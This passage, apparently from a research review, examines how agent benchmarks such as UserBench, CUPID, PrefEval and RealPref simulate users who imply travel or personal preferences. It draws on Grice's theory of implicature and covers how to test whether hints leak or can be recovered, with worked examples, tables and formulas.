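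The single-choice score is good evidence of how well an agent serves this particular traveller. The elicitation figures are weaker evidence of how much the agent would learn from a real person, and they may well be too low for agents that tend to start with an open-ended question.

### Why use such strict rules?

Qian and colleagues generated the travel options in advance because live search results change daily, and because they wanted to test how agents deal with users rather than how well they search the web. A fixed database also guarantees that each part has exactly one best answer.

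In a follow-up paper that addresses the traveller's rules, *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark of user interaction must treat all models alike, and that this "inevitably reduces naturalness". Their example is the step in which the simulated traveller sorts the agent's message before answering. If GPT-4o were free to decide how much to reveal, one agent might meet a chatty traveller and another a reserved one, and the better score might be due to chance.

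This is a strong argument for having rules, but not for any particular rule. A traveller who answers a general question with her two most important preferences would be just as repeatable as one who complains. The current rule has an advantage for training because it rewards agents that think of concrete questions. But an agent may learn to ask a dozen narrow questions of someone who would have given most of the answers in one message.

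### From a test to a training ground

UserRL adapts UserBench into TravelGym, one of its eight training environments. The others include a version of τ-bench, a guessing game and a persuasion task. In TravelGym, an agent earns a reward of 0.2 for a question that uncovers a preference and up to 1.0 for a recommendation, depending on its quality. Qwen3-32B simulated the traveller during training because one run needed about four million replies, and GPT-4o did so in the final test.

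The most successful form of training raised Qwen3-4B's score on the travel tasks from 0.141 to 0.509. A trained Qwen3-8B reached 0.573, compared with 0.364 for GPT-4o and 0.347 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which had this training. Small models can therefore do better than the low scores of 2025. But Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o played the travellers under the same rules, so the agents may have improved both by understanding hints better and by learning to ask the questions that those rules reward.

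Scores are also hard to compare across versions. Qian and colleagues write that even top models did substantially worse in TravelGym than in the original benchmark, although the test data were the same. That is true if TravelGym is compared with the original scores for several choices, where GPT-4o reached 0.710. But GPT-4o and both Gemini models did somewhat better in TravelGym than they had with a single choice in the original benchmark.

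Other researchers have adopted the gyms. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, use them to train agents with a different reward for asking questions. It doesn't depend on the type of question, but on how much the reply changes what the agent does next:

$$\text{gain}_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Bigl(\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Bigr)$$

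Here $y_1$ to $y_L$ are the tokens of the agent's next action, $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $o_t$ is the reply, and π is the probability that the agent assigns to each token. ∅ is the placeholder text "No information found", which replaces the reply. If the real reply doubles the probability of every token, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. An open question that gets a useful answer would get as much credit as a narrow one. In TravelGym, though, the complaint about vagueness also changes what the agent does next, so it might get some credit too.

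*EAU* (2026) also tests agents on the eight gyms. *PrefIx* (2026) applies the idea of implicit preferences to how the agent interacts with the user. For example, a simulated user may want the agent to confirm each step and show this through behaviour rather than stating it.

### Other travellers, and people

An experiment with newer models shows that, under fixed rules, it can matter little which model plays the traveller. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B agents on the gyms with nine different models as the user. Five were general models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and four were small models trained to simulate people. On the travel tasks, an untrained agent scored between 5.6 and 8.0 with all nine, apparently out of 100. Scores that low leave little room for variation, but the best trained agent's scores also varied little, from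 16.8 to 18.0. The scores of an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user varied more, from 9.9 to 15.3.

Phan and colleagues also trained agents with MIMESIS, their own simulator, which learned from human conversations. Averaged over all eight gyms and nine users, these agents scored 29.5, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. On the travel tasks alone, the averages were almost the same, at 13.8 and 13.3. A more lifelike simulator may not help much in a test where rules determine what the traveller reveals. The method from *InfoPO* didn't help on the travel tasks either, with an average of 13.0.

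The newest general models played only the traveller in this experiment, so it doesn't show how well they would plan trips. The scores for GPT-4o and its contemporaries are more than a year old and are probably a poor guide to current agents. As with AppWorld-UL, agreement between simulators doesn't show that people playing the traveller would produce the same scores.

Neither UserBench nor UserRL tests the travel tasks with real travellers. The closest comparison comes from two other gyms, in which five doctoral students in computer science played the user. In the guessing game, the agent must guess what the user is thinking of, and GPT-4o, when it plays the user, answers only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The trained Qwen3-8B solved 23 of the 41 tasks with GPT-4o as the user and 32 with the students. The trained Qwen3-4B solved 25 with GPT-4o and 32 with the students, and it also did better with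 the students on a set of story puzzles.

The students were told not to give the answer away, but they treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. One told the agent that an event "kind of happens in the past, but not that far". Five volunteers who knew the purpose of the experiment aren't representative of paying customers, but they were more helpful than the rules allowed the simulated user to be, and a traveller who wants a good hotel has even more reason to help.

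## When does a statement imply a preference without stating it?

A hint in UserBench works only if it leaves the preference unstated but lets the agent infer it. Qian and colleagues tell the simulator not to write "My preference is...", but a remark can avoid those words and still give the preference away, or be too vague for anyone to guess what the traveller wants. Philosophers of language have studied the difference between saying and implying for decades, and their work suggests how to test such remarks.

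### Saying one thing and meaning another

The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to systematically study the difference between what a speaker says and what she implies, and he coined the word "implicature" for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* article, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies "I have to work." She means that she isn't going, though she doesn't say so. This is a conversational implicature, a meaning that listeners infer from someone's words and their context. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would have implied nothing about the party.

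According to Grice, people expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires. Barb's answer would be irrelevant unless work kept her from the party, so Alan concludes that it does. Bottyán's *The operationality of Grice's tests for implicature* lists six properties that Grice attributed to conversational implicatures. One is calculability, which means that a listener can work out the implicature from the words, the context, shared background knowledge and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. Another is cancellability, which means that the speaker can withdraw the implicature without contradicting herself, as Barb could have done by adding "But I might be able to leave early."

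An entailment can't normally be cancelled. If a traveller says "I'll only take direct flights", this entails that she won't take a flight with a stop, and she can't add "but a stop is fine" without contradicting herself. In odd cases, a speaker can imply something that the statement also entails. A mathematician might say that Tom is 67 to imply that his age is a prime number, which also follows from the number itself. Such cases are unlikely in travel requests, so a benchmark can safely treat an entailed preference as stated.

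Grice counts a preference as an implicature of a remark only if the listener must assume that preference to make sense of the remark as cooperative, and the speaker expects the listener to realise this. A hint is weaker. "It's a busy week" may make it slightly more likely that a traveller wants a direct flight, but the remark makes sense without that assumption, and the traveller may not expect anyone to make it.

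Bottyán argues that cancellability is the only one of the six properties that works as a practical test, but that it isn't sufficient. "Everyone speaks only one language" can mean that each person speaks just one, or that they all speak the same one. Adding "although no one language is spoken by everyone" causes no contradiction, but it may only select one of these two literal meanings. An irrelevant remark also passes the test. "I had toast for breakfast, but I don't mind changing planes" is consistent, even though the first clause implies no preference about flights.

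### Two conditions that pull against each other

An implicit expression in a benchmark must not state the target preference outright, because the agent would then only have to copy what the user said. Competent readers must still be able to infer the preference fairly reliably. Otherwise, the agent loses points for missing something the user's words didn't convey.

The conditions conflict because the details that rule out other interpretations also bring a remark closer to a plain statement. Suppose a traveller wants a direct flight. "I don't want to change planes" is clear, but it states the preference in other words. "It's going to be a busy day" doesn't mention flights, and could just as well mean that the traveller wants to leave early or sleep on board. A usable remark has to fall between these two.

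Context can ease the conflict. "I have to work" doesn't mention the party, but few people would misunderstand it, because Alan's question narrows what the answer could mean. Similarly, "my day is packed" is a clear answer to "Would you mind a stopover?" but a poor one to "Any preferences for the flight?" A test of the remark should therefore include the conversation the agent would have seen before it.

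### Does the remark state the preference?

To test for leakage, judges read the remark in context, along with the target preference, and decide whether the speaker has stated that preference. They can check whether she could add that she prefers the opposite without contradicting herself. In *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a study of what questions imply, people rated separately whether a text implied the speaker's intent instead of stating it and how likely a reader was to infer the target meaning. Separate ratings make sense because a remark can do well on one and badly on the other.

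A remark can state a preference without using any of the words a keyword search would look for. *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2024) treats a verbatim mention of the target as a failure but accepts synonyms as a form of indirectness. One of its sample remarks is a request for a "budget-friendly menu" when the possible price ranges run from inexpensive to very expensive. This states the preference without using the word "inexpensive". RealPref, the benchmark in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), has a category for users who avoid words like "prefer" and use devices such as rhetorical questions. "Who on earth enjoys changing planes?" would fit that category, but most judges would probably say that it leaks the preference.

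What counts as leakage also depends on what the benchmark tests. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether a personal assistant learns from a user's reactions to what it does. If the assistant has just sent a message without asking, the user may tell it to check with her before sending anything. This states a preference openly, but it isn't leakage in this benchmark because the assistant has to learn from such feedback. It would be leakage if the user stated the same rule before anything had gone wrong.

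### Can readers recover it?

Testing recoverability requires a second group of people, because the judges already know the target. These readers see the conversation and the remark, then choose the speaker's preference from a list. The result depends heavily on the other options. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), a friend who is asked about Alex's performance replies only "Alex sang a song." The options are that the performance was dull, that Alex sang a song, that the friend really likes talent shows, and that she is in love with Alex. Readers could easily choose the literal answer, but few would choose either of the last two. In *DRInQ*, every wrong answer is an interpretation of the same question that would be reasonable in some other situation, which makes the test much harder.

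Readers should also be able to choose several answers or none. Mannekote and colleagues had crowdworkers tick every value that a remark supported, and failed any remark with several ticks as ambiguous. For example, "a luxurious seat" on a flight could mean premium economy, business or first class. If readers had to pick one, many might choose business class, and the remark would look clearer than it is.

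The remark may have had no effect even if a high share of choices are correct, because most travellers would prefer a direct flight anyway. A control group that sees the same conversation and list without the remark can show how much of the result comes from common sense. *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) used a group like this in an experiment about simple shapes. Some participants learned that a speaker had used the word "blue" for one of three objects and bet on which one she meant. Others bet after learning only that she had used a word they didn't know, which measured how likely each object was to be mentioned at all.

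The same check works with models. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether the wording of the replies gave the answer away by showing a model each request and four possible replies, without the user's preference or situation. They discarded an item if the model chose the reply that followed the preference in more than one of three attempts.

If people given the remark make a choice more often than the control group does, the remark changed their choices, but this doesn't show that they reasoned as Grice describes. Some could have combined the remark's literal meaning with what they already thought likely. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) compared Frank and Goodman's account with a simpler model of a listener who does only that. The distinction matters less to someone writing a benchmark, provided that people can infer the preference from the remark and the remark doesn't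 state it.

### An invented example: the packed day

An agent asks a traveller whether she has any preferences for her flight. She answers, "My day's packed, so I'd like to spend as little time in transit as possible." The target preference is a direct flight, which nine of ten judges say she implied without stating. She has stated that she wants a short journey, but she could add "though one quick change is fine" without contradicting herself.

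Twenty readers then choose what she most likely wants, and 20 other people choose without seeing her answer.

| Preference | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 6 | 14 |
| Short layover | 3 | 3 |
| Early departure | 4 | 2 |
| Airport near the city centre | 3 | 1 |
| Ticket that she can change | 4 | 0 |

The share choosing the target rises from 30% to 70%. In bits, the gain is

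$$\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 1.2$$

A gain of one bit means the remark doubled the share, and a gain of two bits means it quadrupled the share. The gain is best read alongside the share. A remark that raises the share from 5% to 20% gains two bits, although most readers still miss the target. One that raises it from 80% to 95% gains only a quarter of a bit.

With 20 readers, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% runs from about 48% to 85%, and the control group's 30% is just as uncertain. If the remark had no effect, a difference this large between the groups would occur by chance in about one experiment in 40. This is fairly good evidence that the remark moves readers towards direct flights, but not quite enough to conclude that more than half of all such readers would choose them. If 70 of 100 readers chose direct flights, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

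Six of the 20 readers chose another answer, some of them a short layover, so an agent that books one hasn't necessarily misunderstood the user. Misreadings become more likely when a task depends on several such remarks. If readers infer each of four preferences correctly 70% of the time, independently, they infer all four correctly only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A benchmark author could place the remark after a question about stopovers, or accept a short layover as a second correct answer.

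### Should the agent infer or ask?

An agent that thinks a traveller is 70% likely to want a direct flight could book one or ask her first. The better choice depends on how much a mistake would matter. Suppose the right flight is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one nothing. Booking now is worth 7 points on average, and booking after a clear answer is worth 10, so the answer is worth 3. The agent should ask if the question takes less than 3 points' worth of her time and patience. If she can easily exchange a wrong booking, so that it is still worth 9 points, booking now is worth 9.7 on average and the answer is worth only 0.3.

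Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this reasoning into a procedure for language models. The value of a question q is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here b is the agent's current belief about what the user wants, $b_y$ is its belief after the answer y, and V is the expected value of the best action under a belief. The agent asks the most valuable question if that question's value exceeds the penalty for asking it, and otherwise acts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the procedure in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers set the penalty themselves, but the agent would have to estimate it for a real user.

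Users can also correct an agent's mistake without being asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility and finds that asking often brings no benefit when corrections take little effort. On household tasks without such corrections, the paper's agent reached preference satisfaction rates of 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned longer, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to be a good substitute for weighing the value of a question.

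A question is also a greater burden if the user is already supervising several tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent that searches for the missing information itself leaves the user free to help with other work, and that an agent that does ask can keep working while it waits for an answer.

UserBench can't show whether an agent makes this choice well, because even "Would you like a direct flight?" only gets another hint.

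### How well do people and models recover what someone implies?

People often disagree about what a remark implies. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked 51 people to sort 30 messages to a chatbot by whether the writer mainly wanted information, wanted guidance or was expressing a feeling. For the median message, 72% chose the most common answer, but the share ranged from 43% to 100%. These categories are broad, and readers may well disagree more about which of two similar preferences a remark implies, such as a direct flight or a short layover.

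Models are worse than people at recognizing what a speaker implies, especially in real conversations. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models, given a short exchange, rated a belief the speaker had implied as more likely true than false. On 144 invented exchanges, people scored 91% and the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, scored 81%. On 50 exchanges from recorded telephone calls, people scored 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%. In one call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home.

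Every other model scored below 50% on the telephone calls. The correct answer was always "true", so these models were leaning towards "false" rather than guessing at random. The comparison with people isn't exact, because people rated each belief on a seven-point scale and passed if their average rating was above their usual level. Still, the larger gap on real speech suggests an agent's success with a benchmark's invented hints may overstate how well it would understand real users.

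Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also ran a control that left out the speaker's words. Two models still correctly inferred "not all" for every sentence with "some", apparently because they had learned that this conclusion is usually correct. Without such a control, their scores would have seemed to show that they understood the remark.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature later in the conversation. If the traveller with the packed day adds "actually, my meeting just moved to Friday", the agent should no longer assume that she needs a direct flight. In the same study, the best model both recognised the implicature and became less confident in it after a cancellation in 76% of the invented exchanges and 40% of the real ones. People did both in 90% of the invented exchanges and 72% of the real ones.

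When all the answers are plausible, models tend to read too much into a remark. On 400 hard items from *DRInQ*, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, while human annotators averaged 88%. In one item, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to lower the volume, but a model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. The gap overstates the models' general weakness, because Arai and Ren chose items on which models' answers or the original label had differed from people's answers, and kept only those on which at least four of five annotators agreed. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

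Newer models still overuse a preference once they know it. Lu and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a user's preference and two situations, only one of which called for following it. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from a list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. In their written answers, the models followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs, though most did much better when choosing from a list. Multiple-choice tests may therefore overestimate how well an agent will behave.

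Inferring a preference can be much harder than acting on it. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested this on household tasks in *Inferring the Unspoken*, although their agents had to infer preferences from a person's past actions instead of remarks. On tasks about how to handle and store objects, GPT-5.5's plans averaged 6.07 edits from the correct ones when it had only the past actions. The distance fell to 2.41 when the model first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and to 0.14 when the researchers gave it the correct preference.

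## How do benchmarks check their implicit statements?

Qian and colleagues write that they validated UserBench's 902 implicit remarks, checking that each one clearly implies a preference without stating it. They don't report, in the paper or its appendix, who judged the remarks, how many judges there were or how often the judges agreed.

The traveller with the packed schedule, who prefers "travel routes that minimize transit time", openly states a preference for short journeys and leaves the agent to infer that she wants the direct flight. But among the sample flights from New York to San Francisco, the direct one takes six hours and the one with a stop takes eight, so an agent can choose correctly by picking the shorter flight, without inferring anything about stops. A check of her remark alone would miss this shortcut, because it depends on the list of flights.

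### Rewriting during the conversation

When the agent asks a good question, GPT-4o writes the traveller's reply, so the agent doesn't read the validated remark itself. GPT-4o has instructions to use the remark as "inspiration" and adapt it to the conversation, and it also receives the preference in plain words. The printed prompt has a space for the preference but no separate space for the remark, although one space may hold both.

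Another prompt covers preferences that the traveller volunteers. If a remark doesn't make clear whether it concerns, say, a flight or a restaurant, GPT-4o has to add that information. So the designers apparently expected some of the validated remarks to be unclear on their own.

In the sample conversations, a reply meant to be implicit can come close to a plain statement. Claude 4 Sonnet asked whether the traveller would pay more for a shorter trip, and she answered, "I get restless with long layovers, so I prefer shorter journeys". If the target preference was a short journey or a short layover, she stated it. Some of the fixed replies in this conversation are shorter than their versions elsewhere in the paper, so Qian and colleagues may have condensed her answer too.

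In the clearer case, Qwen3-32B described two hotels and asked the traveller to choose between the cheaper one and Vista Point Lodge. She replied that Vista Point Lodge sounded like it could offer the flexibility she liked. The agent recommended that hotel and earned the full 1.0 for the best option. It didn't have to work out which preference the cheaper hotel failed to meet, because she had practically made the choice for it.

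Two conversations can't show how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to sample and test the replies that agents actually received, because even if all 902 remarks were perfect, the replies might not be good.

### How CUPID checked its dialogues

Fixed dialogues avoid this problem because the checkers and the tested model can read the same text. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed dialogues in its 756 items. Each item has eight earlier conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. The model has to infer what the user will want this time.

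One of the users, a chemistry teacher, wants slides full of demonstrations and animations for his regular class, but thorough written explanations with small diagrams in the corners for his advanced class. If he asks for slides for the advanced class, the request mustn't mention text or diagrams, and the earlier conversations must contain enough evidence to infer that he wants them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the characters, preferences and requests. Its requests often revealed the preference, so Kim and colleagues had it write each request first with the preference and then without it. GPT-4o played the user in the earlier conversations, working from a checklist of about three points per preference. It hinted at some of these points in each message and continued until the assistant's answer met them all. Kim and colleagues chose a small Llama model as the assistant because a weaker assistant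 would need more feedback, which would give the user more chances to hint.

People then checked the result. For each of the 252 characters there were four tasks. Three asked whether the earlier conversations expressed a particular preference: the one that applies now, a conflicting one from another context, or one that the user used to hold. The fourth asked whether the new request gave the current preference away. To save time, GPT-4o first picked out the user messages that might express each preference. Two annotators per task, recruited through Prolific, then went through the checklist and marked whether the messages or the request "expressed or hinted at" each point. (The published numbers don't quite fit together, since 252 annotators doing 16 tasks each would give four judgements per task.)

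Kim and colleagues revised about 9% of the items by hand. The annotators also rated the realism of the new requests, giving them an average of 4.08 out of 5. That rating doesn't cover the feedback in the earlier conversations, where the hints are.

### What one annotator's mark decides

According to the paper's main text, a preference counted as expressed if at least one of the two annotators marked it. This rule is lenient for the earlier conversations, which are supposed to give enough evidence of the preference, because an item passes even if one annotator sees no sign of it. It is strict for the new request, which should not leak the preference, since the wording is rejected if even one annotator notices it.

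The appendix describes a different rule, under which Kim and colleagues revised the messages if even one of the two annotators found any checklist point missing from the conversations or present in the request.

The difference is large for borderline items. If each reader independently recognises a preference with probability p, the chances that it passes are

$$P_{\text{main text}} = 1-(1-p)^2 \qquad P_{\text{appendix}} = p^2$$

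A preference that half of all readers would recognise passes 75% of the time under the first rule and 25% under the second. If half of all readers would notice a leak, either rule would catch it 75% of the time.

The paper reports no agreement figure for this check. Its three values of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, all concern the method for scoring models' answers. The share of revised items roughly indicates how often annotators objected. With about three points per preference, two annotators make about six marks on a request. If each mark had an independent 5% chance of being an objection, the check for leakage alone would flag 26% of requests. Kim and colleagues revised only 9% of items for any reason, so objections must have been rare.

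This is fairly good evidence that the requests don't reveal the preferences, because the annotators should have objected to even a faint hint. It is weaker evidence that the preferences can be inferred. The annotators saw the preference and a short list of messages that GPT-4o had selected, which makes recognising a hint much easier than inferring the preference from eight full conversations.

No one checked the earlier conversations for leakage either. GPT-4o was instructed to hint, but if the teacher had stated the point outright, for example by writing "keep the diagrams small and in the corners", the annotators would have marked it as expressed and the item would have passed.

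### Implied, or only hard to find?

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, use "implicit" in a rather different sense. Their benchmark, PrefEval, pairs 1,000 preferences with later questions to which an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. This makes a model less likely to respect the preference by luck.

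Each preference comes in one explicit and two implicit forms. In one implicit form, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. In the other, the user reveals the preference in a single sentence of a four-to-eight-turn conversation about something else.

*Towards Natural Personalization*, the paper on RealPref, argues that both of PrefEval's implicit forms are really explicit. It quotes one user who turns down a suggestion with "The documentaries don't really interest me" and another who asks for a gluten-free snack because of a severe intolerance. The criticism is fair for these two examples, because neither user could add that she prefers the opposite without contradicting herself, which suggests that she has stated the preference. But PrefEval's description of the first form also covers a user who only picks the comedy from a list, and that user would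 imply her preference without stating it.

The sentence about gluten is easy to interpret but hard to find, because up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation separate the preference from the question. This suits a benchmark that also tests memory, but a high score on such items is weak evidence that a model understands hints.

Zhao and colleagues curated the items by hand with help from GPT-4 and two Claude models. They report that the model that graded the answers had an error rate of 5% in a manual check of 200 cases. This check did not cover the wording of the preferences.

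RealPref has its own two ways of expressing a preference implicitly. In one, users avoid words such as "like" and "prefer". For example, a user who has just praised dance classes says it is "hard to understand how people drag themselves onto a treadmill". In the other, the preference emerges over several conversations. The same user is willing to try the gym, later can't stick to it, and finally joins a dance class that "feels great".

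These examples are less direct than PrefEval's, but they may also give away the preference. If a user praises dance classes and says she can't see why anyone uses a treadmill, the agent has little left to infer about which she prefers. In the story told over several conversations, the last one nearly states the answer. The story is a better test if the agent sees only the first two, in which the user has given up on the gym but hasn't named an alternative.

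In RealPref, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored clearly lower when users expressed preferences implicitly. This is consistent with the claim that the implicit forms require more inference, but the drop could have other causes. The last form also requires a model to combine information from several conversations, and scores would also fall if some of the hints were too vague for anyone to interpret. The other models' scores changed less, which the paper attributes to their rarely using preferences at all in open-ended answers.

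### A preference that doesn't apply

An agent can read a hint correctly and still do the wrong thing. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who loves spicy food but has just had a wisdom tooth removed. If he asks the agent to order dinner, it should choose something soft. His earlier orders imply a taste for spicy food, so a check of only whether the evidence supports this preference would approve an item with the wrong answer.

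The benchmark IBA-Bench has 6,962 tasks, which GPT-5.1 generated for about $5,000. Its users show their preferences through behaviour, for instance by repeatedly shortening long drafts instead of asking for concise reports. Only about one exchange in a hundred is relevant to the task.

Song and colleagues sampled 200 tasks, about 3% of the total, and had both people and AI models assess them for reasonableness, coherence and consistency with the character. The human annotations agreed 80.2% of the time. Gwet's AC₁ adjusts this figure for the agreement expected by chance:

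$$\mathrm{AC}_1 = \frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_a$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported value is 0.70, which implies chance agreement of about 34%. The AI annotations agreed 94.0% of the time, with an AC₁ of 0.93.

These figures are respectable, but they don't measure whether anyone could infer the user's preference. A user who shortens two drafts is reasonable, coherent and in character, whether or not anyone could tell that he wants all his reports to be concise; he might have been short of time on both occasions. A user who stated his preference outright would also meet all three criteria.

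After the check, Song and colleagues improved their prompts and revised about 10% of all tasks, or nearly 700. Most of the revised tasks therefore can't have been in the sample of 200.

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) uses another recent test set, RPEval-Im, to check whether models can label each preference "apply" or "suppress" for a given request. Earlier conversation implies the preferences in RPEval-Im, while a companion set states them openly. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on "apply" cases and its accuracy on "suppress" cases.

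| Model | Stated preferences | Implied preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.83 | 0.78 |

All four models did worse with implied preferences. They may have missed some hints, and some hints may have been unclear. Testing people on the same items would help distinguish these explanations. Jang and colleagues also translated the set from Chinese. A hint can depend on an idiom or on what counts as polite, so a check of the original sentences wouldn't necessarily cover the translations.

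Their experiments also show that a model can answer badly even when it understands the user's preferences. On BenchPreS, which states preferences openly, Gemma correctly labelled 99% of the preferences that it should suppress. When it wrote a response without labelling them first, it still used those preferences, scoring 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. A benchmark that grades only the final response can't distinguish this failure from a failure to understand the user.

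### How flawed items change a score

Leaked preferences raise an agent's score, and unrecoverable ones lower it. If a share ℓ of the items leak and a share u are unrecoverable, the expected score is

$$S = (1-\ell-u)\,a + \ell\,c + u\,g$$

where a is the agent's success rate with sound hints, c its success rate with plain statements and g its success rate when it has to guess.

In an invented example, a weaker agent understands 60% of sound hints and a stronger one 80%. Both act correctly on 95% of plain statements and guess correctly 20% of the time.

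| Items in the test | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| 20% leak | 67% | 83% | 16 |
| 20% unrecoverable | 52% | 68% | 16 |
| 20% leak and 20% unrecoverable | 59% | 71% | 12 |

When the benchmark has both flaws, the weaker agent's score is almost right, but only because the errors cancel out. The difference between the agents shrinks from 20 points to 12, since both do equally well on leaked items and equally badly on unrecoverable ones. A developer who trained the weaker agent into the stronger one would underestimate the improvement.

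Unrecoverable hints do more damage when a task requires several preferences at once, as in UserBench. Suppose one hint in ten is unrecoverable. An agent that understands every recoverable hint could infer all the preferences for a hotel 81% of the time if there are two (0.9²), but only 66% of the time if there are four (0.9⁴). This may partly explain why scores fall as the number of preferences per booking rises, though the agent also has to ask more questions. The share of preferences revealed wouldn't expose the problem, because UserBench counts a preference as revealed once the traveller has hinted at it, however obscure the hint.

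A result from CUPID puts a rough limit on this kind of damage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered 64.6% of the checklist points when given all eight earlier conversations, and 84.5% when given only those that involved the relevant preference (a partial match counts as half a point). Most of the preferences are therefore recoverable in principle, and much of the difficulty lies in finding the right conversation. But the result can't show how many of the recovered points the user had stated outright.

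### When models check models' hints

Language models had several roles in most of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models that helped write it | What graded the answers | Tested models from the same families |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserBench | GPT-4o | Fixed rules | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| CUPID | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B |
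| PrefEval | GPT-4, Claude 3 and 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 and 3.5 Sonnet |
| RealPref | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini |
| IBA-Bench | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, two Qwen3 models | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-4B |

Related models may share associations that people don't have. Suppose the target preference is a rental car with unlimited mileage, and a model writes the hint "I like to see where the road takes me." People might think of a convertible or a scenic route. A second model from the same family might choose unlimited mileage because it would have written a similar hint itself. That model would approve the item as a checker and then, as an agent, outscore other models that read the hint the way people do.

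For the same reason, the high agreement between AI annotators in IBA-Bench doesn't show that they judge better than people. Two copies of one model would agree even more often, including when they are wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested whether models do better on items written by their own family, because a Claude model wrote most of CUPID and another Claude model scored highest. They took the 64 characters on which models had done worst and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each generate a new set of 192 items. For Claude, they used the original items. They found little sign of such an advantage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet inferred preferences best on all three sets. This is good evidence that the ranking didn't depend on which model wrote the items. It doesn't show that people would read the hints as the models do, because an association shared by all three families would raise every score.

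IBA-Bench raises a similar question about grading. GPT-5.1 wrote the tasks but had no obvious advantage on them, scoring 69.2, slightly below GPT-5-mini. But the best result, 81.9, went to Song and colleagues' own agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the three graders. The small Qwen3-4B, another grader, scored 67.6 without any agent software, compared with 61.7 for GPT-4o. These models may simply have been better at the tasks, but similar scores from graders in other model families would be stronger evidence of that.

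RealPref separates the roles better because the model that graded its open-ended answers came from a different company than either the model that wrote the data or the models that scored highest.

### How well would people do?

A score of 60% is far below human performance if people score 95% on the same items, but close to it if they score 65%. Neither UserBench nor CUPID includes a human score. Qian and colleagues describe managing complex user interactions as "something humans typically excel at", but they didn't have anyone try the task. CUPID's annotators confirmed that the evidence for the preferences was present, but they were shown each preference and didn't have to infer it.

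In the study by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, people recognised what a speaker implied in only 78% of exchanges from real telephone calls, so it would be unsafe to assume that people would score close to 100% on a benchmark's hints. If those hints were equally hard, an agent that scored 60% would have reached about three quarters of the human level, and the 22 points between 78% and 100% would reflect the difficulty of the hints more than the agent's ability.

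Measuring this wouldn't cost much. CUPID's annotators earned £4.50 for 16 tasks, or about 28p per task. At that rate, paying 20 people to read 100 of UserBench's hints each would cost about £560, and paying a control group to read the same conversations without the hints would cost the same again.

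## Does unnatural wording distort tests of honesty and safety?

In tests of conduct alignment, the simulated user applies pressure, makes a false claim or asks for something harmful. In the dispute over the 30-hour-old airline ticket, for example, a simulated customer might write, "I understand what your records show, but I'm quite certain I purchased it this morning. Could you please make an exception?" A real one might write, "no i bought it TODAY, my mums in hospital, just cancel it".

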